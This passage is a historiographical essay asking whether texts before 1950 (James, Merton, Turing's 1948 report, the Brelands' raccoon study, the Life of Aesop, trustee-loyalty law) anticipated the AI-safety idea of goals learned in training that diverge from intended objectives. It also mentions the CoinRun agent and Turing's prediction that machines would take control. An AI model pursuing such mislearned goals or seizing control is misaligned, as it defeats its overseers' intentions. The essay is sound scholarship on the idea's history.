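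William James described another kind of useful substitute in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Eating keeps people alive, but they eat because food tastes good. James wrote that "Not one man in a billion, when taking his dinner, ever thinks of utility." His example is close to the one Hubinger and colleagues gave 129 years later, of a child who dislikes pain.

Someone who searched only stories about robots and disobedient servants would miss both Allport and James, and might report that nobody before 1950 had thought of the idea. Someone who searched for the words "proxy" and "misalignment" might make the same mistake. These errors are as serious as finding a learned goal in the *Life of Aesop*, and they are harder to catch, because readers can check a far-fetched interpretation against the text but can't check a book that the search missed.

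### Using the present on purpose

Few historians now think that anyone can forget the present altogether. Butterfield allowed that studying the past with reference to the present might in some sense be inescapable. Jardine (2003) notes that mainstream historians resisted Butterfield's very broad use of the word "Whig", and that by 1944 he resisted it too.

In "In Defense of Presentism" (1979), the philosopher David Hull argued that historians write for living readers and so have to use language those readers understand. They also have to use current knowledge to work out what the surviving evidence shows. But he held that they mustn't attribute that knowledge to people who didn't have it.

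Turing's 1948 machine, for example, could pick up useless habits along with useful ones. Computer scientists now recognize this as a case of the credit-assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky named in 1961. A historian can legitimately say that the machine had this problem, which helps explain how it worked, but would need evidence from Turing to say that he was worried about credit assignment or the bad habits it might give a machine.

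Laurent Loison, a historian of biology, distinguished several forms of presentism in 2016 and defended one he called critical presentism. A critical presentist uses current science to understand the past, and also uses the past to show that current science could have turned out differently. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of chemistry, has also defended histories that start from present concerns, provided they don't simply celebrate the winners.

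Chang's work on the eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier is a good illustration. Textbooks praise Lavoisier for explaining combustion by oxygen and rejecting phlogiston, the substance chemists had thought burning things gave off. But he also believed that heat was a fluid and that all acids contained oxygen. Anyone who really judged the dispute by modern chemistry would have to fault both sides.

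The theory of learned goals is much younger than modern chemistry and will probably change more. Any judgment of how well an old text anticipates it depends partly on the current version of the theory, and may have to change with it. Under the strictest version of the 2019 definition, which requires a system to search through possible plans, Merton's official qualifies more easily than the CoinRun agent does. If researchers came to agree that a language model's goals mostly come from the characters in its training text, the steward in Luke would be a better guide to AI than he seems now.

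### Why 1950?

Anyone looking for precursors has to choose a cutoff date. 1950 is a reasonable choice because hardly anyone before then had seen a machine learn, so earlier writers must have got their ideas about training from people and animals. But some of the best candidates date from just before 1950, and a cutoff of 1945 would exclude Simon's *Administrative Behavior*, Turing's report and Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority.

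Moving the date one year later would bring in Turing's 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He proposed having the machine educated by a competent schoolmaster who was forbidden any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. He also said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Both ideas are part of the modern worry, but Turing didn't connect them. He expected machines to take over because they would soon be cleverer than we are, and didn't suggest that the schoolmaster might have taught them the wrong thing.

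A cutoff in the early 1960s would add Wiener's article on automation and a paper by the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland, "The Misbehavior of Organisms" (1961). The Brelands rewarded a raccoon with food for dropping coins into a metal box. When it had two coins, it wouldn't let go of them, and spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, even though this lost it food. The Brelands attributed this to its instinct for washing food, so training alone had not produced the behavior. Still, the raccoon had been taught to use coins as a means of getting food, and it ended up clinging to them.

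On Merton's scale, Wiener's article anticipates the badly written objective, because he saw that danger and drew practical conclusions from it. The article only adumbrates learned goals, even though it discusses a checkers machine.

By 1992 the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby were describing organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness, which is James's point about dinner in evolutionary terms. This is very close to the theory of learned goals, with evolution in place of training. A reader who wants to know whether people worried about this before they had learning machines can reasonably stop at 1950, but finding out whether AI researchers invented the idea requires reading up to at least 2016.

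### Three questions for four texts

Merton's scale depends on how much of an idea an author had and what he did with it, so it helps to ask the same questions about every text. For learned goals, three seem essential: whether the author claimed that training produced the agent's goal, whether he explained why nobody noticed during training, and whether he drew a consequence for people who delegate. An author who clearly did all three would have made a prediscovery. One who clearly made the first claim and partly did the other two would have anticipated the idea, and anything less is at most an adumbration. These thresholds are a convention, and stricter ones would be just as defensible.

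| Text | Did training produce the end? | Why did nobody notice? | What follows for delegation? | On Merton's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life of Aesop* | No. Aesop has his own motives before he gets the order. | No explanation, since no learned end is involved. | Masters should take care with orders and treat slaves less harshly. | Adumbration at most |
| The duty of loyalty, as in *Keech v Sandford* | No. The trustee's wish for profit needs no explaining. | Partly. Outsiders can't easily tell how hard a trustee tried. | Courts should take away whatever the agent gains by disloyalty. | Adumbration at most |
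| Merton's 1940 essay | Yes. Discipline and careers turn rules into ends. | Partly. Attachment to rules makes an office efficient in ordinary cases. | Partly. Devoted officials fail when a case is unusual, but he offers no remedy. | Anticipation |
| Turing's 1948 report | Partly. Reward signals form the machine's "character". | No. He expected the character to converge on the desired one. | No. He treats sensible teaching as enough. | Adumbration |

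Butterfield would probably object to the questions, because they come from AI research and none of these authors was trying to answer them. Hull's defense seems adequate here, as long as the answers come from the texts. The "no" entries are not criticisms. Skinner complained about historians who scold classic authors for omitting subjects they never meant to discuss, and it would be silly to blame an eighteenth-century judge for having no theory of motivation.

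In the *Life of Aesop*, Aesop says he takes orders literally to teach his master a lesson. This counts against the reading that the threat of beatings taught him to do so, which would give the text more credit for anticipating learned proxy goals. A social historian would also ask what the story meant to slave owners. Keith Hopkins, a historian of Rome, used it in 1993 as evidence of the tensions between masters and slaves, including masters' fear of slaves cleverer than themselves. If that is what the story is about, its resemblance to a bad reward function is mostly a coincidence.

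Lawyers might say that the duty of loyalty doesn't belong in the table. Many judges developed the rule over centuries, so there is no single author whose meaning we could recover. It also exists to settle who keeps the profit. A defender of including it could reply that the rule applies whatever the agent's motives, and that judges made it strict because they knew how little they could find out about a trustee's efforts. That is a real insight into delegation, but it concerns hidden conduct, and failing to detect a goal created by training is a different problem.

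Merton's essay is the hardest to classify. A generous reader could call it a prediscovery, since he described how training changes what officials care about and considered self-interest as a rival explanation. But he never wrote that a supervisor can't tell the two kinds of clerk apart. Later readers supply that step, which is what Skinner warned against. A stricter reader could also object that the official loves exactly what the office rewarded. Merton also credited Allport with the psychology, so "anticipation" seems about right, and Allport deserves some of the credit.

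Turing's report comes close to a prediscovery of training by reward, but it is only an adumbration of a warning about such training. It is hard to argue that he influenced the method's early development, since the director of his laboratory reportedly dismissed the report as a schoolboy's essay and it remained unpublished until 1968.
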